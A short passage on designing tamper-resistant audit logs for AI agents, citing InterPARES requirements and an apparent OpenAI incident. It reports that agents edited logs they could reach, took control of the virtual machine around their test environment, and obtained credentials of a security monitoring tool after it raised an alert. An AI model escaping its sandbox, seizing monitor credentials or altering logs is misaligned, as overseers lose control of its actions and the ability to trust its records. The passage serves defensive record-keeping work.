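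Separate logging helped in this case. Agents could reach some log files inside their own working environments and often edited them, but these edits had no effect on the transcripts, which a different mechanism recorded. One agent recognised this and described the log it could edit as "Not source of truth". InterPARES's requirement A.7, that the creator identify the authoritative copy, is therefore useful here, provided that this copy is the one the agent can't change. The editable copy would be worth keeping too, because any difference between the two may reveal an attempt at tampering.

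It is hard to say how far away the authoritative log must be kept. On July 9, agents took control of the virtual machine that surrounded their test environment. On July 19, they obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool, less than three hours after the tool raised the alert that led to their discovery. OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials to alter any alerts, but they might have been able to reach a log on another of the company's servers. Sending each entry to an outside keeper immediately would protect it from later changes, but to check whether the entry was true, an investigator would still need a record from the system on which the agent acted.
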